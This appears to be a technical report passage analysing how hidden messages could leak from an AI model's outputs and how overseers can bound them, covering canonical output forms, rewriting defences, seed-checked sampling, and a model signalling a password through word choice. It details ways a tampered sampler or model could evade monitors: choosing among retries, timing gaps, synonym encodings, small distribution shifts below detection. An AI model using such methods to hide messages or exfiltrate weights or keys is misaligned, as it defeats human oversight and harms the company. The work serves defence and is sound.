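| Spacing | Spaces and line breaks between fields | Remove them | Nothing |
| Spelling of numbers | 4.5 or 4.50 | One spelling per value | The value |
| Number precision | A confidence score from 0 to 1, about 62 bits | Round to fixed steps | 6.7 bits at two decimal places |
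| Order of a list | Five different findings, 6.9 bits | Sort by every field in turn | Nothing |
| Optional fields | Present or absent, 1 bit each | Require every field | The value |
| Tool arguments | Two names for one action, 1 bit | Allow one name per action | The choice between real actions |
| Free text | 50 tokens, up to 830 bits | No canonical form; use fixed sentences | The choice of sentence |
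| Length | Short or long answers | Pad to a fixed size | The number of blocks |
| Timing | Early or late answers | Release at fixed times | Whether an answer comes |
| Refusals | A refusal with a written reason | One fixed refusal | About 0.0001 bits |

*RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) defines a canonical form for JSON that deals with several of these. It sorts the keys, removes spaces between elements, and sets one way to write each number and special character. It also forbids two fields with the same name in one object. The document is informational, so it isn't an official internet standard, but several open-source programs implement it.

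Rundgren and colleagues designed the scheme for digital signatures, so a program can sign the canonical form and still send the original text. A defender against hidden messages has to send only the canonical form, because the original's key order and spacing could carry a message.

The scheme also leaves the content of each field alone. It keeps the order of lists, because order often carries meaning, and it preserves nearly every distinct value that a standard 64-bit number can hold. About 2⁶² of those values lie between 0 and 1, so one unrounded confidence score could carry about 62 bits, more than four times as many as the verdict, severity and line number together. Rounding the score to two decimal places leaves 101 values, or about 6.7 bits, and replacing it with "low", "medium" or "high" leaves 1.6 bits.

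Text inside a field can vary in ways that no reader would notice. An accented letter such as "é" can be one character or a plain letter followed by an accent, and Rundgren and colleagues tell programs to preserve whichever form they receive. Metere adds a step that merges such variants, removes invisible characters and replaces letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones. This step can damage legitimate text in some languages, so a company should test it on its own documents first.

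Tool calls also need a restricted format. In one of Tailor's examples, an agent (a model that acts through software tools) can signal by writing "notify" instead of "report". Permitting only one name for each action removes that choice. Even with fixed names, the agent may still be able to choose between two actions that would do the job equally well.

*AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for AI agents, restricts length and timing. Its gateway sends output in blocks of a fixed size and fills any unused space with random data. The gateway has to generate that data itself, because the agent could hide bits in any padding it supplied. The system also collects outside requests and sends them in fixed time windows.

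In Metere's tests, rounding send times to a grid left about a fifth of the timing channel open, whereas releasing messages at a steady pace reduced the measured leak to zero. The second result applies to a sender who produces messages faster than the system releases them. A sender who deliberately waits longer can still create a visible gap, unless the system fills every empty slot with a dummy message. Metere concedes that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send anything.

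Adding a refusal with fixed wording to the 10,000 permitted answers raises the limit by only about 0.0001 bits per answer. But if the assistant may explain why it refused, the explanation is free text, and a sampler could use it whenever a hidden message needs more room.

Tailor combines these pieces into a single upper limit. The model chooses a meaning from a restricted set, and a fixed program turns that meaning into the message. The total leak is then at most the information in the choice of meaning plus an allowance for each channel left open, such as timing or tool calls. The theorem doesn't supply these allowances, so someone has to estimate them, and the accuracy of the limit depends on those estimates.

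Tailor's full system also attaches a cryptographic proof that each message followed the rules. With a proof for every message, the median delay was 27.5 seconds. Proving about one message in six cut the delay on the others to under a millisecond. A code review could perhaps wait half a minute, but a simple checker that the company runs itself could provide most of the benefit of a short form.

### Rewriting text that has to stay free

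Many companies won't give up written explanations, because programmers usually want to know why the assistant rejected their code. At the assumed 0.4 bits per token, a 50-token explanation has about 20 bits of entropy, more than the three fixed fields have. A tampered sampler could raise this to 830 bits.

One response is to have another model rewrite the explanation before anyone outside sees it. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) tests how well this works when the rewriter handles every answer and when a detector selects which answers to rewrite.

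They began with 160 ordinary answers from two open models with about 7 billion parameters, on conversational and technical topics. They then hid messages by three methods. One used a shared list of synonyms, with "begin" and "start" standing for different bits. Another hid one bit in each token by controlling which token the model chose. The third inserted invisible characters. The main comparison used the 104 answers on which all three methods worked.

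The rewriter was Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. It used greedy decoding and had instructions to change the wording while keeping the meaning. The detector combined 17 measurements, mostly based on the probability that two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B, assigned to the text. A separate rule removed all invisible characters, which stopped every message hidden in them.

| When the rewriter ran | Synonym messages stopped | Token-choice messages stopped | Clean answers rewritten |
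|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 103 of 104 | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| Sensitive detector | 72 of 104 | 104 of 104 | 35 of 104 |
| Detector aiming for 1% false alarms | 1 of 104 | 51 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

Rewriting stopped almost every synonym message when applied to all of them, but the cautious detector flagged only one of the 104 for rewriting, so a better rewriter would not have affected the other 103. The detector did better against the token-choice method partly because that method damaged the text, producing misspellings such as "calenders".

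Detection would probably work even less well against schemes that leave the model's distribution unchanged, such as Pang and Bai's list decoding. Dimgba and Williams didn't test such schemes. A company that relies on rewriting should therefore rewrite every answer, or at least every one that leaves the company.

The filter that Metere describes has a similar gap in its default setting. In a test with 20 trials, it flagged every message hidden in synonym choices but only recorded the finding, so all the hidden bits got through. With its synonym rules switched on, the measured leak was zero. The filter can also use an optional rewriting model, but it lets text through unchanged if that model is unavailable. To limit hidden messages, it should block the answer instead.

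The figure of 103 out of 104 comes from a small sample, so the true survival rate could be as high as 5%. The synonym messages were also only one to four bits long. Dimgba and Williams counted a message as stopped if the receiver failed to recover all of it. They acknowledge that some information may still have survived in those cases, and that a different receiver might have recovered the message.

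The attackers chose from a fixed set of methods and couldn't design new ones. In a trial with 48 answers and four rounds, attackers who switched methods after a failure delivered 19 bits in the last round, compared with 10 for those who never switched. The difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Randomizing the rewriter's choices gave no clear advantage over greedy rewriting.

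Greedy rewriting doesn't produce a canonical form, because two equally good answers can still lead to different outputs. In one recorded trial, the rewrites of two answers to the same prompt both began with "Juggling coursework, research" and then diverged. A sender who can predict the rewriter could hide a message in the differences that survive, and Dimgba and Williams didn't test an attacker who tried this. The counting bound is weak here because the number of possible rewrites is enormous.

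The effect on useful text is also uncertain. Rewritten clean answers had an average similarity of 0.96 to the originals, on a scale where identical texts score 1, but the model that rewrote them also supplied the scores. Dimgba and Williams point out that such a measure can't verify that facts are correct or that code works. In a code review, changing one variable name could make the advice wrong. The company could protect names and line numbers by having the rewriter copy them exactly, but the sender's choice of which names and lines to mention would then survive the rewrite too.

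## Sampling with randomness the overseer supplies and checks

Greedy decoding and short forms both limit hidden messages by making the assistant's answers less varied. Seeded sampling can keep the variety. If the overseer supplies the random numbers, different numbers still produce different reviews, but each set has only one correct review. The overseer can then rerun the model with the same numbers to check whether the sampler delivered that review.

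### How a seed fixes the text

Rinberg and colleagues describe two common ways of turning random numbers into tokens. One is the inverse-transform method, which programs such as Ollama use. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains a random number u. In the earlier example, "safe" covers 0 to 0.9 and "fine" covers the rest, so u = 0.437 gives "safe" and u = 0.95 gives "fine".

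vLLM uses the Gumbel-max method, which runs faster on graphics processors. Each token i gets its own random number u_i between 0 and 1, and the sampler picks the token with the highest score:

score_i = ln p_i + g_i, where g_i = −ln(−ln u_i)

This method chooses each token with the right probability, p_i. If E_i = −ln u_i, the score is ln(p_i / E_i), so the chosen token is the one with the smallest E_i / p_i. E_i / p_i behaves like the waiting time for a random event with rate p_i, and the chance that a given event happens first is its share of the total rate, which is p_i.

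Suppose "safe" draws 0.5 and "fine" draws 0.95. Their scores are 0.26 and 0.67, so the sampler has to write "fine", even though it had only a one in ten chance before the draw. Rinberg and colleagues give the correct rule in their prose, but their pseudocode adds the noise to the probability instead of its logarithm, so anyone who implements the method should check the formula. The pseudocode version would choose "safe" 69% of the time instead of 90%.

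One seed determines all the random numbers for an answer, so the answer is a fixed function of the model, the prompt, the files and the seed. The sampling entropy H(Y|X,S,R) in the earlier identity is therefore zero when R is the overseer's seed. An outsider who doesn't know the seed still has 120 bits of uncertainty about the code-review assistant's next answer, but the sampler can't use those bits for a message because the seed determines every choice.

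### Control of the seed and of retries

The scheme fails if the sampler can choose the random numbers, because the overseer's rerun will reproduce whatever text those numbers produced. Rinberg and colleagues warn that every token would still have a normal likelihood, so the text would pass the check.

How much a sampler can hide by choosing its random numbers depends on how those numbers are generated. If it can choose a separate number for every token, it can write any token the model allows. If one seed generates all the numbers for an answer, it has to try seeds until it finds a suitable text. Choosing among k finished texts can hide at most log₂ k bits, so trying 1,024 seeds allows up to 10 bits.

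The same limit applies if the overseer supplies the seeds but the sampler is allowed to request new ones. If the code-review assistant can run four times per answer and the sampler chooses which result to deliver, the sampler can hide 2 bits per answer, or 2.5 kilobytes a day. Hiding 10 bits in every answer would take more than ten million runs a day, which should stand out in the usage records.

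A company can remove most of this choice by computing the seed from a secret key and the number of the request. Running the same request again then gives the same text. But a tampered server could reject an unsuitable result by reporting an error, and the programmer would send the file again under a new number, which gives a new seed. Failed and abandoned requests should therefore count as runs. Rinberg and colleagues likewise require a limit on retries that an auditor can check.

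They are less consistent about who may choose the seed. In their threat model, outside attackers can set it, but one of their trust assumptions is that no attacker can influence it, and they advise operators not to let users set it. An outsider who doesn't know the secret can't put it into a seed, but could search for combinations of prompt and seed that leave the sampler unusually free, so the stricter rule is safer.

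The verifier also has to draw its random numbers in step with the server. Rinberg and colleagues note that some programs, including Ollama, skip the draw when top-p leaves only one possible token. A verifier that doesn't skip it will be one number ahead from then on, and unaltered text will look tampered with. Computing each number from the seed and the token's position avoids this.

Public randomness can also be used to choose among messages that are equally acceptable under a short form. Tailor binds the random number for each message to a public schedule and to the earlier conversation, so that a sender can't keep redrawing until it gets a convenient result. In the earlier example, eight reviews of one file were equally acceptable. The company could list them in a fixed order and use the random number to pick one, which would reduce the 3 free bits to zero. The list has to come from the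 overseer, or at least exist before anyone knows the number. Otherwise the sender could steer the choice by leaving reviews off the list.

### The same problem in cryptography

Cryptographers faced this problem long before language models. Simmons's arms-control example allowed one hidden bit per message, and many digital signature schemes allow much more. In these schemes, the signer draws a new random number for each signature, and every number gives a different valid signature on the same message. A dishonest signer can keep drawing until a signature contains the bits it wants to send. Hiding b bits this way takes about 2^b attempts, as it does with repeated runs of a language model.

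Unique signatures close this channel. In such a scheme, each message has exactly one valid signature under a given public key, so the signer can choose only whether to sign. A cipher can also be designed so that the message, the key and a counter completely determine the ciphertext. Anyone with the public key can check a unique signature, but checking the ciphertext requires the secret key. Seeded sampling is like the cipher because the overseer needs both the model and the seed to check the output.

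Uniqueness gives no protection if the dishonest party made the key, because that party can hide bits in it. A company that suspects the model itself has a similar problem, which the next section discusses.

Another defence, the reverse firewall, is a device that sits between a suspect machine and the network. Without needing the machine's secret key, it mixes its own randomness into each outgoing message so that the message stays valid but no longer reveals the machine's random choices. This works only for signatures and ciphertexts whose mathematical structure allows one valid version to be turned into another at random. Prose has no such structure, and the rewriting models of the previous section are a rough substitute with no comparable guarantee.

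### What the overseer has to trust

Rinberg and colleagues assume that an attacker controls the entire inference server, including the sampler, and works with an outside accomplice who can write prompts. The attacker wants to send out the model's weights.

They model this as a game. The attacker receives n random bits, which stand in for incompressible weights, and writes an answer. A checker blocks the answer or lets it through, and the accomplice tries to recover all n bits from it. A good checker rarely blocks honest answers and gives the accomplice little better chance than guessing. Whether the accomplice knows the seed depends on the version of the game.

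The results assume that the attacker does not control certain parts of the system. A separate gateway must record every prompt, answer and seed in logs that nobody can alter later. It must log the text that is actually sent out, because a compromised server could otherwise log a legitimate answer and send a different one. The verifier must run on isolated machines that can send out little more than their verdicts. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the server can't signal through timing and that every answer corresponds to a request.

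If the verifier checks only some answers, the attacker must be unable to predict which ones. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that when 1% of answers carry hidden messages, a random sample of 460 will include at least one with 99% probability. Finding at least 100 takes a sample of 12,460. The code-review assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, so checking 460 is less than 5% of the work of checking them all. But the day's 100 tampered answers could have carried 12,000 bits, enough for 23 encryption keys of 512 bits.

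Checking every answer before it leaves the server would be safer. The verifier already has the finished text, so it can score all 300 tokens of a code review in one pass instead of generating them one at a time. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that such a pass processes tokens 3 to 10 times as fast as generation does, so checking everything would add roughly 10 to 33% to the computing. A cryptographic proof that the server ran the model correctly would make rerunning the model unnecessary, but *DiFR* cites a proof system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, or about nine days for one code review.

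When an answer fails the check, Rinberg and colleagues suggest generating it again. The second run should use the original seed and a trusted machine. If the suspect server gets a new seed after each failure, it can fail on purpose and choose among the results.

### Scoring a token against the seed

Because of numerical nondeterminism, the verifier has to judge whether rounding could explain a mismatch.

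Rinberg and colleagues calculate the probability that an honest server, with its normal numerical noise, would have produced the delivered token from the recorded seed. They call this the fixed-seed sampling likelihood. For inverse-transform sampling, they center a bell curve on the random number u and measure how much of the curve's area falls on the token's stretch of the line. If the curve has a standard deviation of 0.01 and u = 0.895, "safe" has a likelihood of 69% and "fine" has 31%, because u is close to the boundary at 0.9. If u = 0.5, the likelihood of "fine" is practically zero. The model gives "fine" a probability of 0.1 in both cases, so a verifier without the seed couldn't tell them apart.

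For Gumbel-max sampling, *DiFR* uses the gap between the scores of the token that should have won and the token delivered. In the earlier example, delivering "safe" instead of "fine" leaves a gap of 0.41. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B on the same type of hardware, about 99.9% of tokens had a gap of 0.12 or less.

Conditioning on the seed makes the test much stronger than a comparison of distributions, because a hiding scheme that ignores the seed can't match it, even if the scheme leaves the distribution of text unchanged. The earlier review had 40 exact ties, 171 choices like "safe" or "fine" and 89 certain tokens. A sampler that ignores the seed will pick the same token as the seeded sampler at half of the ties and at 82% of the other choices, which leaves about 51 mismatches. An answer sampled with the seed would have about six, assuming 2% numerical noise.

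*DiFR* illustrates the weakness of scoring text without the seed. In one experiment, it adjusted the temperature of a compressed model until the average surprisal of its text matched that of the original model's text. A detector based on surprisal then did little better than chance, while the seed-based score still worked. The paper also explains that fingerprints of a model's internal calculations can't replace the seed, because a dishonest server can write any text it likes, run the model over it and report genuine fingerprints.

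On the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Rinberg and colleagues found that the likelihood estimate gave about 0.1% of correctly sampled tokens the worst possible score. They therefore added a check on each token's rank in the model's raw scores. A token is "safe" if its likelihood is above a threshold. A token below the threshold is "suspicious" if it ranks among the top R tokens and "dangerous" otherwise.

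A token at a safe position can carry at most log₂ of the number of tokens the verifier would have accepted there, measured in hidden bits. A suspicious token can carry up to log₂ R bits, which is 3 bits for R = 8. A dangerous token can carry as many bits as a free choice from the vocabulary.

### What the tests found

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They took 500 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations and generated up to 500 tokens for each, at temperature 1 with top-k of 50 and top-p of 0.95. The prompt and seed determined about 98% of the tokens, and numerical noise left more than one possible token for the other 2%. On the Qwen3 model, the verifier reduced the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5% of what it would be without verification. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model through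 one terabyte of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

The 0.5% appears to be a share of what a token could carry if the attacker chose it freely from the whole vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is 0.5% of 16.6 bits, or 0.083 bits per token. The factor of 200 is therefore the slowdown relative to an attacker who sends gibberish, which a much simpler filter would catch. Without the verifier, a sampler that hides its message in plausible reviews can send 0.4 bits per token, so the slowdown for the code-review assistant is only about fivefold. For chat at the 1.56 bits per token that Pang and Bai measured on Qwen2, it would be about nineteenfold.

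Even 0.083 bits per token may be too low, because the formula seems to leave out the choice of where to put suspicious tokens. The main results allow up to 0.5% of tokens to be suspicious. A receiver who knows the seed can see where they are, and their positions can carry up to h(0.005) = 0.045 bits per token. Adding this to 0.083 gives 0.13 bits per token, or about 38 bits per review. Chat conversations may also be a poor guide to code review, so the company would have to measure its own rate.

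The paper gives two different false-alarm rates. The abstract has "< 10^{-2}", which is less than 1%, while the introduction has 10^{-2}%, which is 0.01%. The introduction's figure is probably correct, since the graphs show the rate in percent and the abstract could easily have lost a percent sign. The difference matters because the rate applies to each token. At 0.01%, about 3% of 300-token reviews would contain a false alarm, few enough for a company to investigate, compared with 95% of reviews at a rate of 1%.

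In later tests with prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, Rinberg and colleagues saw only a slight loss of accuracy. This is useful for a code-review assistant, which often has to read long files.

*DiFR*, which shares several authors with that paper, gives more detail on how well the seed exposes a dishonest or faulty sampler. It used three open models and 2,000 prompts, with about a million tokens for each setting. Detection improved quickly with more text. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check. Each score is how often text sampled with the wrong seed looked more suspicious than honest text, so 50% is chance.

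| Tokens checked | Wrong-seed text ranked as more suspicious |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 10 | 87% |
| 30 | 98% |
| 100 | 99.99% |
| 300 | 100% to two decimal places |

One code review is therefore enough to catch a sampler that ignores the seed throughout. A sampler that alters only a few tokens is harder to catch. In another test, the sampler followed the seed except at 1% of tokens, where it picked one of the top two at random. On the Qwen3 model, averaging the scores failed to separate this text from text produced on a mixture of hardware by a sampler that always followed the seed. Using only the largest gaps separated them perfectly, but required 10,000 tokens, or about 33 reviews. A sampler that chose between two tokens at 1% of positions could have sent 100 bits in that much text, and more if the receiver could tell which positions had changed. *DiFR* recommends running several detectors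 at once, because the best one depends on how the tampering is spread across the text.

The noise from an honest server depends on how closely the verifier's machine and software match the server's. For the Qwen3 model on identical hardware and software, 99.9% of tokens had a gap of at most 0.01. When the server used an older type of processor, 1% of tokens had a gap above 0.61. When a different program ran the model, 1% had a gap above 2.26, and *DiFR* left those runs out of its main comparison. The company should therefore verify on the same type of machine with the same software.

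Commercial services seem to be noisier than a controlled machine. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt with one seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times and drew the answers as a tree that branches wherever two of them diverge. About 95% of the points in the tree had only one continuation, compared with 99.8% for Llama 3.1 8B on their own machine. These percentages overstate how repeatable the models are, because once an answer has separated from all the others, every later point on its branch can have only one continuation.

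*DiFR* notes that a verifier can also run a seed-based check long afterwards, on any request that the server logged with its seed. Neither paper tested speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. *DiFR* proposes that the server record how it arrived at each token. A tampered server could falsify that record to make an improper token look valid, so the verifier would need to check the record too.

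Rinberg and colleagues also suggest that when several tokens are plausible under the seed, an honest server could always pick the first in alphabetical order. A verifier applying the same rule would see fewer mismatches. Some would remain, because rounding can also affect whether a token counts as plausible.

### What the theorems support

Rinberg and colleagues prove three limits on hidden bits, but two of them need correction before anyone uses them for a budget. The figures below come from putting numbers into the formulas in the paper's March 2026 revision and don't appear in the paper.

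Theorem 5.1 concerns a checker that accepts an answer if its surprisal, given the seed, is at most τ bits per token. At most 2^(ℓτ) answers of ℓ tokens can pass, because each has probability at least 2^(−ℓτ) and the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. It is therefore correct that an accepted answer can hide at most ℓτ bits, even if the receiver knows the seed.

The theorem also limits the share of honest answers that the checker blocks to at most V^ℓ × 2^(−ℓτ), where V is the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an answer of 300 tokens and τ = 1, this limit is 2^4,683, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed 1. The limit is below 1 only if τ is greater than log₂ V, or 16.6 bits for this vocabulary. No token can carry more than log₂ V bits, so the theorem gives a useful limit on false alarms only when its limit on leaks is useless.

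Markov's inequality gives a more useful guarantee. The average surprisal of honest answers is their entropy H, so at most a fraction H/(ℓτ) of them can exceed the threshold of ℓτ bits. If honest answers have 6 bits of entropy left once the seed is known, a threshold of 60 bits blocks at most 10% of them. The true fraction is probably much lower, and a company can measure it on honest text.

The other two theorems make the simplifying assumption that, at each position, the seed permits exactly one token with probability 1 − p and q tokens with probability p, independently of other positions. Rinberg and colleagues suggest p = 0.02 and q = 2 as a rough description of their results. Both theorems also assume that the receiver doesn't know the seed.

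Theorem 5.3 limits the sampler to (p + δ) log₂ q bits per token, where δ is a safety margin. This holds if the random number for each token depends on the text so far and the server has time to try only a limited number of continuations. Without the margin, the limit is 0.02 bits per token. For the code-review assistant, that is 6 bits per answer, or 7.5 kilobytes a day instead of 150. Sending a 512-bit encryption key would take 86 answers instead of five.

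The margin can't be negligible for answers this short. With p + δ = 0.04, the theorem's proof bounds the chance of exceeding the limit at 9% per attempt, so it guarantees nothing after eleven attempts. At p + δ = 0.1, that bound drops to about one in 100 billion per attempt, but the limit rises to 30 bits per answer.

Counting the permitted answers gives a tighter limit. On average, each position multiplies the number of permitted continuations by 1.02. After 300 tokens there are 1.02³⁰⁰ ≈ 380 permitted answers on average, and log₂ 380 is about 8.6 bits. The average of a logarithm can't exceed the logarithm of the average, so the sampler can hide at most 8.6 bits per answer on average. This holds even if the sampler has unlimited computing power and the receiver knows the seed.

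Theorem 5.2 is meant to be stronger still, in return for a more demanding system. The server must ask a trusted machine for each random number and gets the next one only after it has committed to a token. The seed must also be longer than the answer could be, which for 300 tokens means about 5,000 bits. The printed limit per token is

log₂ q − h(1 − p) − (1 − p) log₂(q − 1)

For p = 0.02 and q = 2, this is 1 − 0.141 − 0 = 0.859 bits. That is 43 times the limit from Theorem 5.3 and more than twice the 0.4 bits per token in the assistant's text without any check.

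The formula doesn't fit the theorem's system because it describes a channel that gives the receiver the wrong token 98% of the time. With only two tokens, the receiver could reverse everything he reads and be right 98% of the time. In the theorem's system, the seed forces 98% of the tokens regardless of the message. If the two tokens are equally likely, a forced token matches the intended one half the time. The receiver then sees the intended token 51% of the time, and the limit is 1 − h(0.49) = 0.0003 bits per token.

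This corrected limit holds only if the server can't access future random numbers. If it had all of them in advance, it could plan which free tokens to use. A standard result in coding theory shows that it could then send almost the full 0.02 bits per token, even though the receiver doesn't know which tokens were free.

| Basis for the limit | Bits per token | Bits per answer | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
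| Sampler keeps to the model's probabilities, no seed check | 0.4 | 120 | 150 kB |
| 0.5% result of Rinberg and colleagues | 0.083 | 25 | 31 kB |
| Theorem 5.2 as printed | 0.859 | 258 | 322 kB |
| Count of permitted answers | 0.029 | 8.6 | 10.7 kB |
| Theorem 5.3 without its margin | 0.02 | 6 | 7.5 kB |
| Theorem 5.2 with forced tokens corrected | 0.0003 | 0.09 | 108 bytes |

Seed checking protects large secrets much better than small ones. At 7.5 kilobytes a day, the one-terabyte model would take about 365,000 years to leak, but a 512-bit key would leak in about 14 hours even at 108 bytes a day.

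All the limits based on p = 0.02 assume ordinary prompts. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find prompts with more free positions, but they don't estimate how many more. If 10% of positions were free, the limit calculated from the number of permitted answers would be 41 bits per answer, and a key would fit in 13 answers. However, the company can measure each answer's capacity for hidden data instead of relying on an average. While scoring an answer, the verifier can also count how many tokens it would have accepted at each position. The logarithms of these counts add up to the answer's capacity, which the company can deduct from the receiver's budget before sending the answer.

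## Whether a model can shift its own distribution to carry signals

A seed check relies on the model's probabilities being free of hidden messages, so it can't detect a message that the model encodes in them. An overseer can still put an upper bound on the message's size, but this requires a second model. The overseer also has to be careful with greedy decoding and known seeds, because both can make the signal clearer.

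### One private bit and two synonyms

Suppose a model writing a review has to describe a function as "quick" or "fast", and either word would do. The model has read a password in a configuration file. It gives "quick" a probability of 0.8 if the next bit of the password is 1, and 0.2 if the bit is 0. The two bit values are equally likely, and the sampler picks the word at random according to the model's probabilities.

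A receiver who doesn't know the seed gets a noisy copy of the bit, which is wrong one time in five. Each word appears half the time overall, so the word has one bit of entropy. For someone who already knows the password, h(0.2) = 0.722 bits of that entropy remain. The word therefore conveys

1 − h(0.2) = 0.278 bits

A receiver who knows the seed can work out the random number u behind the draw. With inverse-transform sampling, a u below 0.2 gives "quick" for either bit, and a u above 0.8 gives "fast" for either bit. In between, which happens 60% of the time, the word matches the bit exactly. The receiver knows which draws these are and ignores the others, so on average he gets

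0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 bits

Gumbel-max sampling gives the same result when there are only two words.

Greedy decoding always picks the likelier word, "quick" for a 1 and "fast" for a 0, so the receiver gets the full bit every time. The contrast with random sampling is even larger when the model's preference is slight.

| Probability of "quick" for a 1 and for a 0 | Receiver lacks the seed | Receiver has the seed | Greedy decoding |
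|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.278 bits | 0.6 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.0003 bits | 0.02 bits | 1 bit |

Lowering the sampling temperature partway, to T = 0.5, changes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.94 and 0.06. The word then conveys 0.68 bits, even to a receiver without the seed.

Greedy decoding can also erase a signal. If the model gave "quick" a probability of 0.9 when sending a 1 and 0.6 when sending a 0, greedy decoding would choose "quick" both times. The greedy text would carry no information about the bit, while sampled text would carry 0.09 bits. A defender can't rely on this, because a model built to signal would keep one probability above 0.5 and the other below it.

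Removing the sampling noise stops a tampered sampler because it leaves it no choice of output, but it lets a signalling model send more. In the two-term identity, the sampling entropy falls from 0.722 bits to zero, while the dependence on private input rises from 0.278 bits to 0.6 or 1. A company that suspects both the sampler and the model should therefore sample with seeds that it supplies and checks, and keep those seeds secret from outside readers of the reviews. If it published the seeds so that outsiders could also verify the sampler, this model could send more than twice as much.

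### Why rerunning the model does not help

The verifier runs the same model on the same prompt, file and seed. The password is still in the file, so the model again gives "quick" a probability of 0.8, the same random number picks the same word, and every token passes. More precise arithmetic or better-matched hardware makes no difference, because there is no mismatch to find. Rinberg and colleagues' guarantee, which sets limits of a few bits per answer, therefore covers only the sampler.

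A rerun can reveal something if the overseer changes the input. The company could replace the password and score the delivered review again. If the probability of "quick" moves from 0.8 to 0.2, the wording depends on the password, which has nothing to do with the function's speed. The company has to know which secret to replace, though, and it can't replace one that the model memorised in training, because that secret is in the weights and therefore present in every rerun.

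### Limiting the message with another model's surprisal

An overseer who trusts neither the sampler nor the model can score the text with an independent reference model. Let P be the distribution of the text actually sent and Q the distribution that the reference assigns. The average surprisal of the sent text under the reference is

Σ P(y) log₂ (1 / Q(y)) = H(P) + D(P‖Q) ≥ H(P)

The divergence can't be negative, so the average surprisal is at least the entropy of the sent text. The hidden bits can't exceed that entropy, so they can't exceed the average surprisal either.

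Suppose the code-review assistant's text averages 0.5 bits of surprisal per token under the reference. A 300-token answer can then hide at most 150 bits, whoever the sender is, and a day's output at most 187.5 kilobytes. The earlier limit of 120 bits per answer applied only to text that followed a clean model's probabilities. The extra 30 bits come from differences between the two models, which a dishonest sender could use. At the higher limit, a 512-bit encryption key could fit in four answers instead of five.

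The limit depends on a few details of the scoring:

- The reference must not know the secret. If it reads a file containing the password, it may find a review that quotes the password unsurprising, so the company should black out the password first.
- Top-p and top-k have to be off in the reference. Otherwise a single token outside its shortlist has infinite surprisal.
- The reference may split text into tokens differently from the assistant. As with entropy, counting tokens can only raise the figure, so the limit still holds.
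- The company should score every answer, since a sample could miss a few stuffed with random tokens.

Rinberg and colleagues describe a filter of this kind as a first defence that takes little compute. A reference model trained on harmless traffic computes each message's perplexity, which is 2 to the power of its average surprisal per token, and flags messages with a high value. An average of 0.5 bits per token gives a perplexity of 1.41. They object that an attacker can hide data while keeping the perplexity natural. This is a good objection to using the filter as a detector, but an attacker who keeps the perplexity below 1.41 also hides less than 0.5 bits per token.

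The company can claim more if a seed check has shown that the sampler is honest. A signalling model can't use the sampling entropy, so the company may subtract it. If S is the secret and X is everything the reference reads, then

I(S;Y|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,S) ≤ average surprisal − sampling entropy

For the code-review assistant, this is 150 − 120 = 30 bits per answer, so sending a 512-bit key would take at least 18 answers. In the synonym example, a reference that gives each word a probability of one half has an average surprisal of one bit, so the difference is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits, the same amount that the receiver gets.

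The subtraction is valid only if the receiver doesn't know the seeds. A receiver who knows them can remove the sampling noise, so the limit returns to 150 bits.

### What a small shift gains

Apart from signalling with its probabilities, a model can raise the entropy of the text, which gives every kind of sender more room. Suppose a clean model would write "safe" with probability 0.9 and "fine" with probability 0.1, and the suspect model shifts these to 0.8 and 0.2. The entropy rises from 0.469 to 0.722 bits, a gain of 0.253. The divergence from the clean distribution is

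0.8 log₂ (0.8/0.9) + 0.2 log₂ (0.2/0.1) = 0.064 bits

For small shifts, the gap between gain and cost is wider. If the model adds δ to the probability of "fine", then for small δ

entropy gained ≈ 3.17 δ

divergence ≈ 8 δ²

A small shift from the model's original distribution changes entropy roughly in proportion to the size of the shift. Divergence is zero when there is no shift and positive for a shift in either direction, so its slope at zero shift is zero. A shift one tenth as large therefore adds about a tenth as much entropy but causes only about a hundredth of the divergence. At an exact tie, entropy is already at its maximum, so no shift can increase it.

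The table applies Stein's lemma to both cases to show how many such choices an overseer needs for the best test to miss the shift only one time in 1,000. The lemma uses the divergence in the opposite direction, from clean to shifted text, which is 0.053 bits for the larger shift.

| Probability of "fine" rises from 0.1 to | Entropy gained per choice | Divergence per choice | Choices needed to detect it | Entropy gained by then |
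|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.253 bits | 0.064 bits | About 190 | About 48 bits |
| 0.11 | 0.031 bits | 0.00078 bits | About 13,200 | About 410 bits |

A model that makes smaller shifts over more choices therefore gains more before the overseer notices, but the total remains small. To keep the total divergence fixed over n choices, the model has to shrink each shift in proportion to 1/√n, so the total gain grows only as √n. The earlier example had 171 choices of this kind in each review, or 1.71 million a day. By Cachin's result, a warden who never accuses the innocent will miss a total divergence of one bit at least half the time. At that divergence, the day's gain is about 1,500 bits, which is enough for two encryption keys but only about 0.1% of the 1.2 million bits the text had before the shifts.

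The synonym signal is a bigger problem because it needs no shift on average. "Quick" and "fast" each appear half the time. If they are also equally likely under the reference, the divergence of the overall text is zero, and scoring more reviews won't reveal the signal. The overseer would have to sort the reviews by the password bit each one encodes. A company knows its own passwords, but it would also have to guess which word in which review stands for which bit.

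### Where a trusted reference could come from

The surprisal limit holds as long as the reference has no access to the message. The reference can share the suspect model's tendencies, and even its secret code, because the original proof already allows the receiver to have the code.

For a secret in the input, the closest reference is the suspect model itself, run on a copy of the file without the secret. If the model isn't sending hidden messages, the reference's surprisal should barely exceed the sampling entropy, so the limit will be tight. This doesn't work for a secret in the weights.

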